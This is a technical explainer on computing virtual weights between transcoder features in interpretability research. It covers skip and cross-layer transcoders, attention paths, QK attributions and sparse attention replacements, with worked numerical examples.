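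With two layers in between, there are four routes: the direct one, one through each skip connection, and one through both in turn. Each additional layer doubles the number. To get the sum over all of them, one can start with d_s and, at each layer in between, add what that layer's skip matrix makes of the current vector. The dot product of the final vector with e_t is the total. For layers 2 and 3 between a source in layer 1 and a target in layer 4, this is

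e_t · (I + W_skip(3)) (I + W_skip(2)) d_s

where I is the identity matrix. The skip connections in the source's and target's own layers play no part, because the former reads the stream before the source writes to it and the latter writes only after the target has read.

Computing only d_s · e_t for skip transcoders misses these routes, and in the example it gives 1 instead of 3. Comparing direct weights from transcoders trained with and without skip connections can also be misleading, because with skip connections, part of the connection between two features may be in W_skip.

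Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues (2025), in their part of a joint review of circuit research by five organizations, describe the source as having an "effective decoder" at each later layer. In the example, this is (2, 1, 1) by the time layer 3 reads the stream. The group hoped that skip transcoders would provide some of the benefits of cross-layer transcoders with fewer resources. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better at the same sparsity but did not improve the replacement score, which measures how much of the model's computation the features capture. They generally did worse than ordinary transcoders except when very few features were active. One suspected cause is that a skip connection passes on everything in the stream, including the errors of earlier transcoders. On a small Llama model, skip connections seemed to help somewhat, though less than a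 cross-layer transcoder did.

### Cells and images

The derivation doesn't require the tokens to be ordinary text. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) applies the same factorization to a model that identifies cell types. Its input is a list of gene names, ordered mainly by how active each gene is in the cell. The model is based on Pythia-410M, so attention and the MLP run in parallel within a layer. The formula still holds because the source feature's layer writes to the residual stream before a later layer's MLP reads from it.

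For one heart cell, the model correctly answered "endothelial cell of artery". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. Hosokawa and colleagues traced back from a strongly active feature in the last layer and found large contributions from features for the genes VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, which biologists all associate with endothelial cells. The circuit also contained many features that responded to the wording of the prompt instead of the genes. Of 20 randomly chosen features in one layer, seven consistently matched a specific gene or gene family.

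The transcoders were also fairly inaccurate. Replacing all the MLPs with them raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. By this measure, the transcoders recover about 79% of what the MLPs contribute, and the virtual weights describe the recovered part. The three genes make biological sense, but they come from the attributions for a single cell, so they don't show that the same fixed weights matter for endothelial cells in general.

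Ding and colleagues study how image models recognize abstract concepts such as "angry", which they suspect the models infer from concrete cues like fire. They use the same formula, but their transcoders have a Top-k activation instead of a ReLU. In each layer, the 1,024 features with the largest preactivations keep their values, and the rest become zero. If t is selected, its activation equals its preactivation, and the source's contribution is again z_s V_st. They therefore state the result as conditional on which features are selected.

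This condition is stricter than the one for a ReLU. Whether a ReLU feature is active depends only on its own preactivation, but a Top-k feature's preactivation must also be among the k largest in its layer. A source can therefore turn off a target even when the virtual weight between them is positive. Suppose k = 1 and, without the source, the target has preactivation 2 and another feature, with encoder vector (1, 1, 0), has preactivation 1. The source, with d_s = (2, 1, 0) and activation 1.5, has virtual weight 1 to the target and 3 to the other feature. It raises the target's preactivation to 3.5 and the other feature's to 5.5. The other feature is now selected, and the target's activation falls from 2 to 0.

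These transcoders imitate their model much more closely than those for single cells. When Ding and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs of the image model CLIP, its accuracy on their icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. But the transcoders used 1,024 active features, more than the 768 dimensions of the stream, which makes reconstruction much easier than with a few dozen. The target's preactivation is then a sum of up to 1,024 contributions from each earlier layer, and a single virtual weight accounts for only one of them.

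## The sum over decoder layers in cross-layer transcoders

A CLT feature has one decoder vector for its own layer and one for each later layer, so its virtual weight to a target combines several dot products. Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder vectors that write to the residual stream before the target reads it, and take the dot product of this sum with the target's encoder vector:

V_st = e_t · [d_s(ℓ_s) + d_s(ℓ_s + 1) + … + d_s(ℓ_t − 1)]

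### Which layers count

As in the derivation for per-layer transcoders, the stream x that the target reads includes the outputs of the MLPs in layers 1 to ℓ_t − 1. In the replacement model, each of these outputs is a CLT reconstruction, and the source adds z_s d_s(ℓ) to the one for its own layer and to every later one. The source reads the stream only once, so the same activation z_s multiplies all of its decoder vectors. Apart from anything that attention carries, its total contribution to x is

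z_s [d_s(ℓ_s) + d_s(ℓ_s + 1) + … + d_s(ℓ_t − 1)]

and the dot product of this with e_t is z_s V_st.

The sum stops at layer ℓ_t − 1 because the target reads the residual stream before the MLP in its own layer writes to it. The source also has a decoder vector for layer ℓ_t, but its output there comes too late to affect the target.

In the running example, let the source be a CLT feature in layer 1 with decoder vectors D1 = (2, 1, 0), D2 = (0, 1, 1) and D3 = (1, 0, 3) for the first three layers. The target t is in layer 3 and has encoder vector e_t = (1, −1, 2), as before. Only D1 and D2 count:

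V_st = D1 · e_t + D2 · e_t = 1 + 1 = 2

When its activation is 1.5, the source writes (3, 1.5, 0) in layer 1 and (0, 1.5, 1.5) in layer 2, which contributes 3 to the target's preactivation. Wrongly including D3 would raise the weight from 2 to 9.

The layer at the other end of the sum, the source's own, is just as easy to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues describe the sum in words as covering the decoders "in between these two features". Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply the same formula to image models such as CLIP and refer to the intermediate layers between the features. Taken literally, both descriptions exclude the source's own layer and would give a weight of 1 in the example, but the formal definition by Ameisen and colleagues includes it. If the target is in the next layer, the source's own layer is the only one in the sum, and the formula is the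 same as for per-layer transcoders.

The model computes the scores for possible next tokens from the final residual stream, after every MLP has written to it, so the source feature's direct weight to a score uses all of the feature's decoder vectors.

Python's range(ls, lt) excludes lt, so a loop over it covers layers ls through lt − 1, as the sum requires. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that uses this code, checks the formula on a toy CLT with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. Each preactivation matched the sum of its incoming contributions to within about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that a trained CLT imitates a language model well.

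### Different output directions at different depths

Unlike a per-layer transcoder feature, a CLT feature has no single output direction, because the relevant sum of decoder vectors depends on the layer at which the target reads. We can call this sum the source's effective decoder at that layer. The table shows it for the source in the example, along with the virtual weight to a target that reads the direction (1, −1, 0).

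| Target's layer | Effective decoder of the source | Weight to a target that reads (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | (3, 2, 4) | 1 |

The effective decoders at layers 2 and 4 are about 48 degrees apart. In skip transcoders, a feature's effective decoder also changes with depth, but the same skip matrices determine the change for every feature. In a CLT, each decoder vector has its own trained parameters.

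Let u be the target in the last row, with e_u = (1, −1, 0). Its weight of 1 is the sum of 1 from D1, −1 from D2 and 1 from D3, so the layers partly cancel. Larger effects in individual layers can therefore add up to a small virtual weight. If the source has activation 1.5, switching it off lowers u's preactivation by 1.5, but removing only what it writes in layer 2 raises that preactivation by 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an experiment that changes a feature's output in one layer tests only part of the connection.

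Cancellation can also reflect what the original model does. If layer 1 writes a signal and layer 2 erases it, a CLT could represent both steps with one feature for which D2 = −D1. Its weight to every target in layer 3 would be zero. Per-layer transcoders would need a second feature in layer 2 to erase the signal, and that feature would not change the first feature's direct weights to layer 3.

Summing over decoder layers matters more when features spread their output widely. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers and others write strongly all the way to the last, with most somewhere in between. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the share of a CLT feature's decoder norm that goes to later layers was generally above 0.8 for features that don't match an individual neuron, and around 0.5 for a group of late-layer features whose encoder vectors do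 match one. Using only the first decoder vector would therefore miss much of what a typical feature writes, especially when the target is many layers away.

In the joint review of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues report testing cross-layer transcoders in which each feature uses the same decoder vector for all layers. This variant needed learned offsets and scaling factors for each layer to work well. Even then, it did no better than another weight-sharing design, which performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters.

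If two per-layer features have the same decoder vector, they have the same weight to any given later target. Two CLT features can share their first decoder vector but differ in the rest, so they may have the same weights to nearby targets but different weights to distant ones.

### Computing the weights with running sums

For a single source feature, we can keep a running sum of its decoder vectors, which avoids adding them up again for every target. At each later layer, we multiply the encoder matrix by the sum so far. This one matrix-vector product gives the weights to all features in that layer.

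The same procedure works for all the features that read at layer k. Let C_k(ℓ) be the matrix whose columns are their effective decoders at layer ℓ. Then

C_k(k + 1) = W_dec(k→k)

C_k(ℓ + 1) = C_k(ℓ) + W_dec(k→ℓ)

V(k→ℓ) = W_enc(ℓ) C_k(ℓ)

A model with 16 layers has 120 pairs of source and target layers, so summing the decoder matrices for each pair before multiplying by the encoder matrix takes 120 large matrix products. Multiplying each decoder matrix by the encoder matrix separately and then adding the results would take 680.

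Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The CLT's 8.9 million decoder vectors contain about 18 billion numbers, which take up 37 gigabytes at two bytes each. Processing one source layer at a time reduces this to at most 4.3 gigabytes. The full set of virtual weights is even larger, with 4.3 billion for a single pair of layers, so here too it is usually better to compute only the weights of interest.

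It is easy to be off by one layer when computing the sum with a library's cumulative-sum function. The review describes a decoder array with axes for the source layer, the feature, the output layer and the dimensions of the stream. A standard cumulative sum along the output-layer axis includes the current layer at each step, so the correct entry for a target in layer 3 is the one for layer 2. Using the entry for layer 3 gives the wrong value of 9 from the example. Entries in the decoder array for output layers before the source layer must also be zero, since a feature has no decoder vectors there.

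Layer numbers can differ between a model and its cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer model whose first layer has no MLP, so its CLT has only 17 layers. Shifting all the layer numbers by one doesn't change the sum, but using the model's numbering for the target and the CLT's for the source adds or drops a decoder vector.

Readers can try the calculation on existing CLTs. Hanna, Piotrowski, Lindsey and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* (2025), an open-source library for tracing circuits on individual prompts, supports CLTs for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. It also supports per-layer transcoders for the first two models, so readers can compare the two kinds of transcoder on those models.

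### When one weight replaces a chain

When per-layer transcoders have a chain of similar features, each activating the next, a CLT can replace the chain with one feature that has a direct weight to the final target.

Suppose the per-layer transcoders in the running example have a feature A in layer 1 with decoder vector (2, 1, 0), and a feature B in layer 2 with encoder vector (1, 0, 0), decoder vector (0, ½, ½) and no bias. The virtual weight is 1 from A to t, 2 from A to B, and ½ from B to t. If nothing else affects B, each unit of A's activation adds 1 to t's preactivation directly and 2 × ½ = 1 through B. The CLT feature has the same total effect of 2 without B, because its second decoder vector, (0, 1, 1), equals B's output when A has activation 1.

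The two descriptions can give different inputs to t when another feature switches B off. If A has activation 1.5, B has preactivation 3. If another feature lowers that preactivation by 4, B turns off and t receives only 1.5, directly from A. The CLT feature still contributes 3, which is 1.5 too much unless another CLT feature offsets the excess.

Heimersheim and Turner observed that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same in their research model. As the stream grows, normalization shrinks the influence of what early layers wrote, so later layers have to amplify an early signal by writing it again to keep it usable.

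Ameisen and colleagues consider shorter paths one of the most important advantages of CLTs. They measured path length in attribution graphs, which connect the features active on one prompt according to their attributions. They made all the connections positive, scaled those entering each node to sum to 1, and defined a path's strength as the product of its connections. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path length from the input tokens to the output was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features.

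For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with per-layer transcoders contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced all of them to features in layer 1. This leaves fewer features to interpret and lowers the risk of a gap in the path because a transcoder failed to learn one of the features.

Shorter paths also leave fewer places for reconstruction errors to enter. On another prompt, the two kinds of transcoder had similar completeness scores, which measure how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of errors: 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders. The replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output traces all the way back to the input tokens, was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders. We would expect this gap if a small loss at each step added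 up over a longer path. But in the replications on GPT-2 and a small Llama model that Lindsey and colleagues describe, CLTs generally did better, though not dramatically.

A CLT graph can also omit interactions between features. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT misrepresents the original model's mechanism to the extent that the model works this way. If the CLT merged a step from Copenhagen to Denmark, it would remove part of the reasoning as well as the repetition among the seven Copenhagen features.

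Training can favour such shortcuts. For each feature, the sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues is proportional to

tanh(c · ‖D‖ · z)

where c is a constant, z is the feature's activation and ‖D‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. When A has activation 1.5 in the example, B has activation 3. The product ‖D‖ · z is then about 3.4 for A and 2.1 for B, or 5.5 together. For a single CLT feature with decoder vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), it is only 4.0. For small values of c, the penalty is nearly proportional to these numbers, so one feature is cheaper than two. For large values, tanh is close to 1 for every active feature, and one feature costs half as much as two.

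*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes a Boolean function by a known method. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the model's multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that produce the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties can favour this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but that alone doesn't establish which is right. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

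A large weight between distant layers in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could represent a signal that persists across those layers, or several steps that the CLT has merged. A per-layer weight is less ambiguous because it covers only what one layer writes, but a researcher has to follow more of them.

### Why steering can count an effect twice

A simple way to strengthen a feature in the original model, based on the formula for V_st, is to add the feature's decoder vector for each layer to the residual stream as the model runs that layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can count the effect twice, because the original MLPs are still running and may respond to the vectors added in earlier layers.

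Suppose the original model works like the chain from A to B. Adding D1 = (2, 1, 0) after layer 1 causes the layer 2 MLP to write an extra (0, 1, 1). If the experimenter also adds D2 = (0, 1, 1), the extra output in layer 2 becomes (0, 2, 2), and t's preactivation rises by 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 2. The excess can compound over many layers.

The sum is correct in the replacement model because the CLT replaces the MLPs. When the source's activation rises by 1, the source adds D1 in layer 1 and D2 in layer 2, and no original MLP remains to add D2 again. Other CLT features may respond to the change, but V_st excludes their responses because they act through indirect paths.

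Ameisen and colleagues avoid double-counting in the original model with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and start from the MLP outputs of an ordinary run. For each layer in the range, they multiply the change in the feature's activation by the feature's decoder vector for that layer and add the result to the MLP output. They then hold these outputs fixed and let the model run normally from the end of the range. In the example, patching layers 1 and 2 raises t's preactivation by 2, the correct amount.

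The drawback is that MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change, so the choice of range affects the result. On a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through other features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before the range reached layer 13, and to shrink as the range extended over those later features.

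Constrained patching is also a weak test of a virtual weight. If the range extends to the target's layer and the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct effect on the target is nearly guaranteed to match the prediction, because the experimenter has written that effect into the residual stream. The effects in layers after the range are more informative, because the model's own MLPs can respond to the patch there.

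## Why the weight is exact only on paths that bypass attention

The formulas for V_st leave out any influence that attention heads carry from the source to the target. This matters even when the two features are in neighbouring layers, since attention usually comes between the layers' MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path by which a source can influence a target.

| Path | What lies between source and target | Contribution to h_t |
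|---|---|---|
| residual-direct | only the residual stream | z_s V_st |
| attention-direct | one or more attention heads, but no other feature | z_s × a fixed number × the attention weights on the route |
| indirect | at least one other feature | depends on whether that feature is active |

The first row is exact in the replacement model, apart from normalization. The cross-layer source in the running example has V_st = 2 on this path, regardless of the attention heads' outputs.

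The source's contribution through indirect paths isn't proportional to its activation, because each intermediate feature applies its own nonlinearity. Suppose a layer 2 feature has encoder vector (0, 1, 0), bias −2 and decoder vector (0, 0, 1) for layer 2, and reads only what the source wrote in layer 1, D1 = (2, 1, 0). When the source has activation 1.5, this feature has preactivation −0.5 and is inactive. When the source has activation 3, the feature has activation 1 and adds 2 to the target's preactivation. Doubling the source's activation raises the residual-direct contribution from 3 to 6, but the indirect one from 0 to 2.

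Attention-direct paths have no such threshold. For a given attention pattern, their contribution is proportional to the source's activation, like that of the residual-direct path, and researchers usually report the two contributions as a single number.

### The direct connection on one prompt

That number is the edge between two features in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues compute it in the local replacement model, with its frozen attention patterns and normalization denominators, as

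z_s × [sum over ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1 of e_t · J_ℓ d_s(ℓ)]

although they write the factors in the opposite order. J_ℓ is the Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives, from the stream at the source's position, just after the MLP of layer ℓ, to the stream that the target reads. The calculation also holds the MLP outputs fixed, because any response from them would belong to an indirect path.

We can expand J_ℓ into a sum over routes. At each attention sublayer, the signal either stays in the stream, which multiplies it by the identity matrix I, or passes through a head from position q to position p, which multiplies it by A_pq W_OV. The matrix for a route is the product of the matrices for its steps.

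Suppose the source and target are at the same token, and layers 2 and 3 have one head each, with OV matrices W_2 and W_3. The heads attend to their own token with weights α_2 and α_3. For a source in layer 1 and a target in layer 3, the two Jacobians are

J_1 = (I + α_3 W_3)(I + α_2 W_2) = I + α_2 W_2 + α_3 W_3 + α_3 α_2 W_3 W_2

J_2 = I + α_3 W_3

If we keep only the I in each factor, the sum in the edge formula becomes e_t · d_s(1) + e_t · d_s(2), which is V_st. The virtual weight is therefore the part of the edge that uses only identity steps, and every other term contains at least one attention weight. Routes through attention multiply in the same way as routes through skip connections, but a skip matrix has the same strength on every text, so the skip routes add up to a fixed number.

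When the target is at a later token than the source, there is no identity-only route, because only attention can move a signal between tokens. The whole edge is then attention-direct. Heads in these language models attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so a signal that has moved to a later token can't return. For two features at the same token, the only attention that matters is therefore each head's attention from that token to itself.

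There are (n + 1)^L routes between two features at the same token, where L is the number of attention sublayers between them and n is the number of heads in each sublayer. Only one of these routes avoids attention. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so there are 13 routes between neighbouring layers, 2,197 across three attention sublayers and about 1.8 trillion from the first layer to the twelfth. In a cross-layer transcoder, every decoder vector has its own set of routes. There are even more routes between features at different tokens. If the tokens are ten apart, for example, a chain of two heads can pass the signal on at any of 11 positions.

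Ameisen and colleagues get the total without listing the routes by running one backward pass from each target, which gives the edges from all its sources at once. But the total doesn't show which heads were responsible, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the exponential number of routes makes this hard to work out. It is still hard to work out with cross-layer transcoders.

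### The fixed part of an attention route

Each attention route also has a fixed part. For a route through heads 1 to k, it is

e_t · W_OVᵏ … W_OV¹ d_s(ℓ)

where the superscripts number the heads. Ameisen and colleagues count these numbers as virtual weights too. On a given prompt, however, the contribution is the fixed part multiplied by the source's activation and by every attention weight on the route, which makes it harder to analyse.

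Dunefsky and colleagues calculate the fixed part for a single head by multiplying the target's encoder vector by the transpose of the head's OV matrix. The result, W_OVᵀ e_t, acts as an encoder vector for whatever the head picks up. Its dot product with a token's embedding measures how strongly that token would drive the target if the head moved it, and its dot product with a feature's decoder vector measures the same for that feature. The vector is fixed, so anyone with the weights can find the strongest tokens and features without running the model.

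Different heads can connect the same pair of features with very different strengths. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that an OV matrix has as many rows and columns as the stream has dimensions, but its rank is only the dimension of the head. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, so each OV matrix maps at least 704 dimensions of its input to zero. A source feature that writes entirely within those dimensions has no attention-direct connection through that head, however large its virtual weight to the target.

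*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) maps the fixed channels between a model's heads and neurons from the weights alone. It notes that transcoder features could be added in the same way, since they also read and write through linear transformations. Such a map would cover every channel the weights allow, including those not used on any prompt.

Turner and colleagues calculated a full set of fixed weights for a model with one layer and four heads. These roughly 331 million weights connect tokens, positions, transcoder features and next-token scores. Based on the matrix sizes, about 168 million of them go through an OV matrix and another 105 million help set the attention scores. Attention is therefore involved in about 82% of the fixed weights, even though the model has no chains of heads.

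Ameisen and colleagues see two obstacles to computing a separate set of weights for every head in larger models. The weights are of little use without understanding where each head attends, and they leave out chains of heads.

### A head that reverses the sign

In the running example, suppose a head in layer 3 has an OV matrix that turns (x1, x2, x3) into (0, 0, −x1), and it attends to its own token with weight α. For each unit of its activation, the source has written D1 + D2 = (2, 2, 1) to the stream before the head reads it, so the head adds α × (0, 0, −2). The target reads the stream with e_t = (1, −1, 2), so it receives −4α from the head and 2 − 4α in total.

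| α | Residual-direct | Through the head | Total per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The virtual weight V_st is 2 in every row, but the source excites the target in the first, has no direct effect in the second, and inhibits it in the third. So V_st can have the wrong sign for the direct connection even when both features are at the same token.

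The reversal follows from the direction that the target and the head read together. Since W_OVᵀ e_t is (−2, 0, 0), that direction is (1 − 2α, −1, 2). When α exceeds 0.5, its first coordinate is negative, so a positive first coordinate in the input lowers the target's preactivation instead of raising it.

Fixed weights can still set limits on the total. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, so this head contributes between −4 and 0 per unit of activation, and the total lies between −2 and 2. For two features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, there are 12 fixed parts to calculate, one per head. If the parts with the opposite sign to V_st add up to less than V_st in size, attention can't reverse the total's sign at the same token. If they add up to more, a reversal is possible but may never happen, because the heads involved might never attend strongly to their own token at the same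 time. Between distant layers, there are too many chains for this check to be practical.

At the first token of a text, a head can usually attend only to that token, so α is 1 for every head on every text. The direct connection is then a fixed number other than V_st. In the example it is −2.

The virtual weight doesn't measure the source's effects on other tokens. Suppose the source has activation 1.5 at both the target's token and an earlier one, and the head gives these tokens attention weights of 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. The source then contributes 1.5 × (2 − 0.25 × 4) = 1.5 from the target's own token and 1.5 × 0.5 × (−4) = −3 from the earlier one. The target's preactivation falls by 1.5, whereas the virtual weight alone would predict a rise of 3.

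Connections between tokens can be central to a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and found direct edges from features for Michael Jordan to the score for "basketball". These features are active at the name, several tokens before the model makes its prediction, so only attention heads can carry their effect. A dot product between the features' decoder vectors and the output direction for "basketball" would not measure this effect.

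### Position weights that nearly cancel

Turner and colleagues found a case where attention almost completely cancels a set of large direct weights. These weights start from token positions rather than transcoder features. The model adds a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding, and that vector has a fixed weight to every feature. Their model has no normalization, so the direct contributions are exact.

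The target feature fires strongly only on newline tokens. Its 50 highest activations were all in repeated blocks of declarations, which are common in languages such as Java and C#. But its largest positive direct weights came from positions. The newline token had only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens had the strongest negative weights. Anyone looking only at the largest positive weights would conclude that the feature depends mainly on a token's position.

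The feature also receives position information through attention, from the positions that the heads attend to. Turner and colleagues compared this input with the direct input from position at every position in 271 texts: the 31 that activated the feature most, 120 others that activated it and 120 chosen at random. In a linear fit, the input through attention fell by 0.993 for each increase of 1 in the direct input (r² = 0.912). Their sum was a roughly constant bias that never exceeded about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

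Attention to code tokens such as "public" and ");" turns the feature on. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar tokens and receive similar amounts of input from them. But the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, which raise the amount of attention input the feature needs, so it usually fires only on newlines. The important direct weights here are these negative ones, and they can be understood only together with the attention input.

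This result shows that a trained model can have large, correctly calculated direct weights whose effect almost disappears. But it comes from one feature in a tiny model, and position vectors are present in every text, so training would favor cancelling their unneeded effects. The result therefore doesn't show how often attention cancels the direct weight between two transcoder features.

### What freezing the attention patterns leaves out

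Freezing the attention patterns makes each feature's preactivation a sum of contributions, which researchers can rank and trace back. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the OV matrices stay in the calculation, so effects can still pass from one token to another.

Dunefsky and colleagues froze the attention patterns because an earlier feature's effect on where a head attends can be very nonlinear, unlike its effect on what the head moves. They argue that knowing what the head moves is still very informative.

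Changing where a head attends can affect the target as much as changing what the head moves. In the running example, suppose the source has activation 1 and the rest of the stream at that token has a first coordinate of 1, so the head reads a first coordinate of 3 with the source and 1 without it. Suppose also that the first coordinate is 0 at all other tokens, and that the source draws the head's attention away from its own token, so that α is 0.25 with the source and 0.75 without it. The head contributes −2 × 0.25 × 3 = −1.5 to the target with the source and −2 × 0.75 × 1 = −1.5 without it. Because these contributions are equal, switching off the source lowers the target's preactivation by 2, but the edge computed with frozen attention is 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1.

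Ameisen and colleagues traced how their model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" when the prompt already supplies the N. The word "National" had very little influence in the graph. They suspect it matters mainly by changing where heads attend, which their method does not explain. Their perturbation experiments also kept the attention patterns fixed, so they can't test this.

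Attribution graphs don't show why attention heads attend where they do, and sometimes that is the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains direct edges from features for "Sally" to the prediction, which show that the model copied the name but not that heads attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B but doesn't show how the model determined that option B was correct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also lists attention routing among the things these graphs leave unexplained.

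### Fixed weights between queries and keys

The scores behind an attention pattern have fixed weights of their own. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of feature directions, the score x_pᵀ W_QK x_q becomes a sum over pairs of features. For feature i at p and feature j at q, with directions v_i and v_j and activations z_i and z_j, the pair contributes

z_i z_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

The factor in brackets is fixed, except in models with rotary position embeddings. The number of possible feature pairs is the square of the number of features, and each head has its own set.

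Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions and used them to revisit the earlier failures. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at the "Sally" token, only where it affected the scores of 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This effect passes entirely through the attention pattern, so neither V_st nor the fixed part of an OV route could have predicted it.

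Another of their cases shows attention determining which fixed connections carry the signal. The model outputs "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, features at the word "banana" had strong edges to later features, which represented plausible properties in the yellow prompt and discordant statements in the red one. The banana features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained this. The set of heads carrying the signal differed clearly, and it depended on how the colour features matched the banana features. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

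To find out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues had to avoid long chains of heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connected only features in adjacent layers, so no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. However, edges through an MLP are then no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders solve. The team had also tried methods that keep transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up across layers and dominated the graphs.

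A large fixed weight between a query feature and a key feature doesn't guarantee much attention, because attention also depends on the scores at other positions. For example, a pair with fixed weight 0.5 and activations 2 and 3 adds 3 to the score for the head's own token. If the only other position has score 0, the head gives its own token about 95% of its attention. If the other position also has score 3, the head gives its own token 50%. With the head from the running example, the source's direct effect on the target is about −1.8 per unit in the first case and 0 in the second.

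Turner and colleagues show that when one attention score changes, the effect on a target is proportional to the difference between what the head would bring from that position and the average of what it currently brings from all positions. Moving attention among positions therefore has no effect on the target if they would all contribute the same amount.

Competition for attention can also create rules that require a token to be absent for a feature to fire. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature that normally fires at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends to an earlier "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Such rules were more common in higher layers. A list of a feature's strongest positive connections would not reveal them.

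*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) simulates competition for attention using only the weights. For each head, it computes the scores between all pairs of autoencoder features and converts them to attention weights, as if every feature in the dictionary were a position in the context. It then looks for features that attend mostly to a few others and features that receive a lot of attention. In a real text, only the tokens present compete, each with many features active at once, so these simulated weights seem better suited to finding specialized features than to predicting α on a prompt.

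*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable parts of the space in which queries and keys interact, without autoencoders, probes or any training, so the pairs need not come from a trained dictionary.

### Sparse replacements for attention

Other researchers change the attention layers themselves so that fewer routes need explaining. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse. In one case study, where the model had to give the opposite of "large", five query–key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the total attribution from features for "large" to the answer "small". This small number let the researchers investigate which features had produced the queries and keys.

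Studying single heads may be misleading if a model spreads one function over several of them. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) tested this with multitoken transcoders, which imitate an attention layer. Each feature has an encoder at the position it reads from, a decoder at the position it writes to, and its own fixed combination of the original heads' attention patterns. Transcoders restricted to one head per feature usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and their features looked harder to interpret. If this preliminary result holds up, computing a separate fixed weight for each head would often split a single connection across several weights.

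Multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they do not explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but struggled to do so accurately with a reasonable number of simple pairs. In almost every version, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they added.

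Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces an attention layer with many simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined these heads with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered the model's induction circuit, but did not find more interesting circuits involving transcoder features. The researchers attribute this to the limited abilities of such a small model.

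Lindsey and colleagues noted in their 2025 review that nobody had reproduced graphs with attention explanations on open models. In February 2026, the interpretability group OpenMOSS introduced "complete replacement models". OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* describes them as combining transcoders and Lorsa heads to make the whole model sparse. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now lets readers generate graphs with attention explanations for Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head, it lists the query and key features that contributed most to the head's attention.

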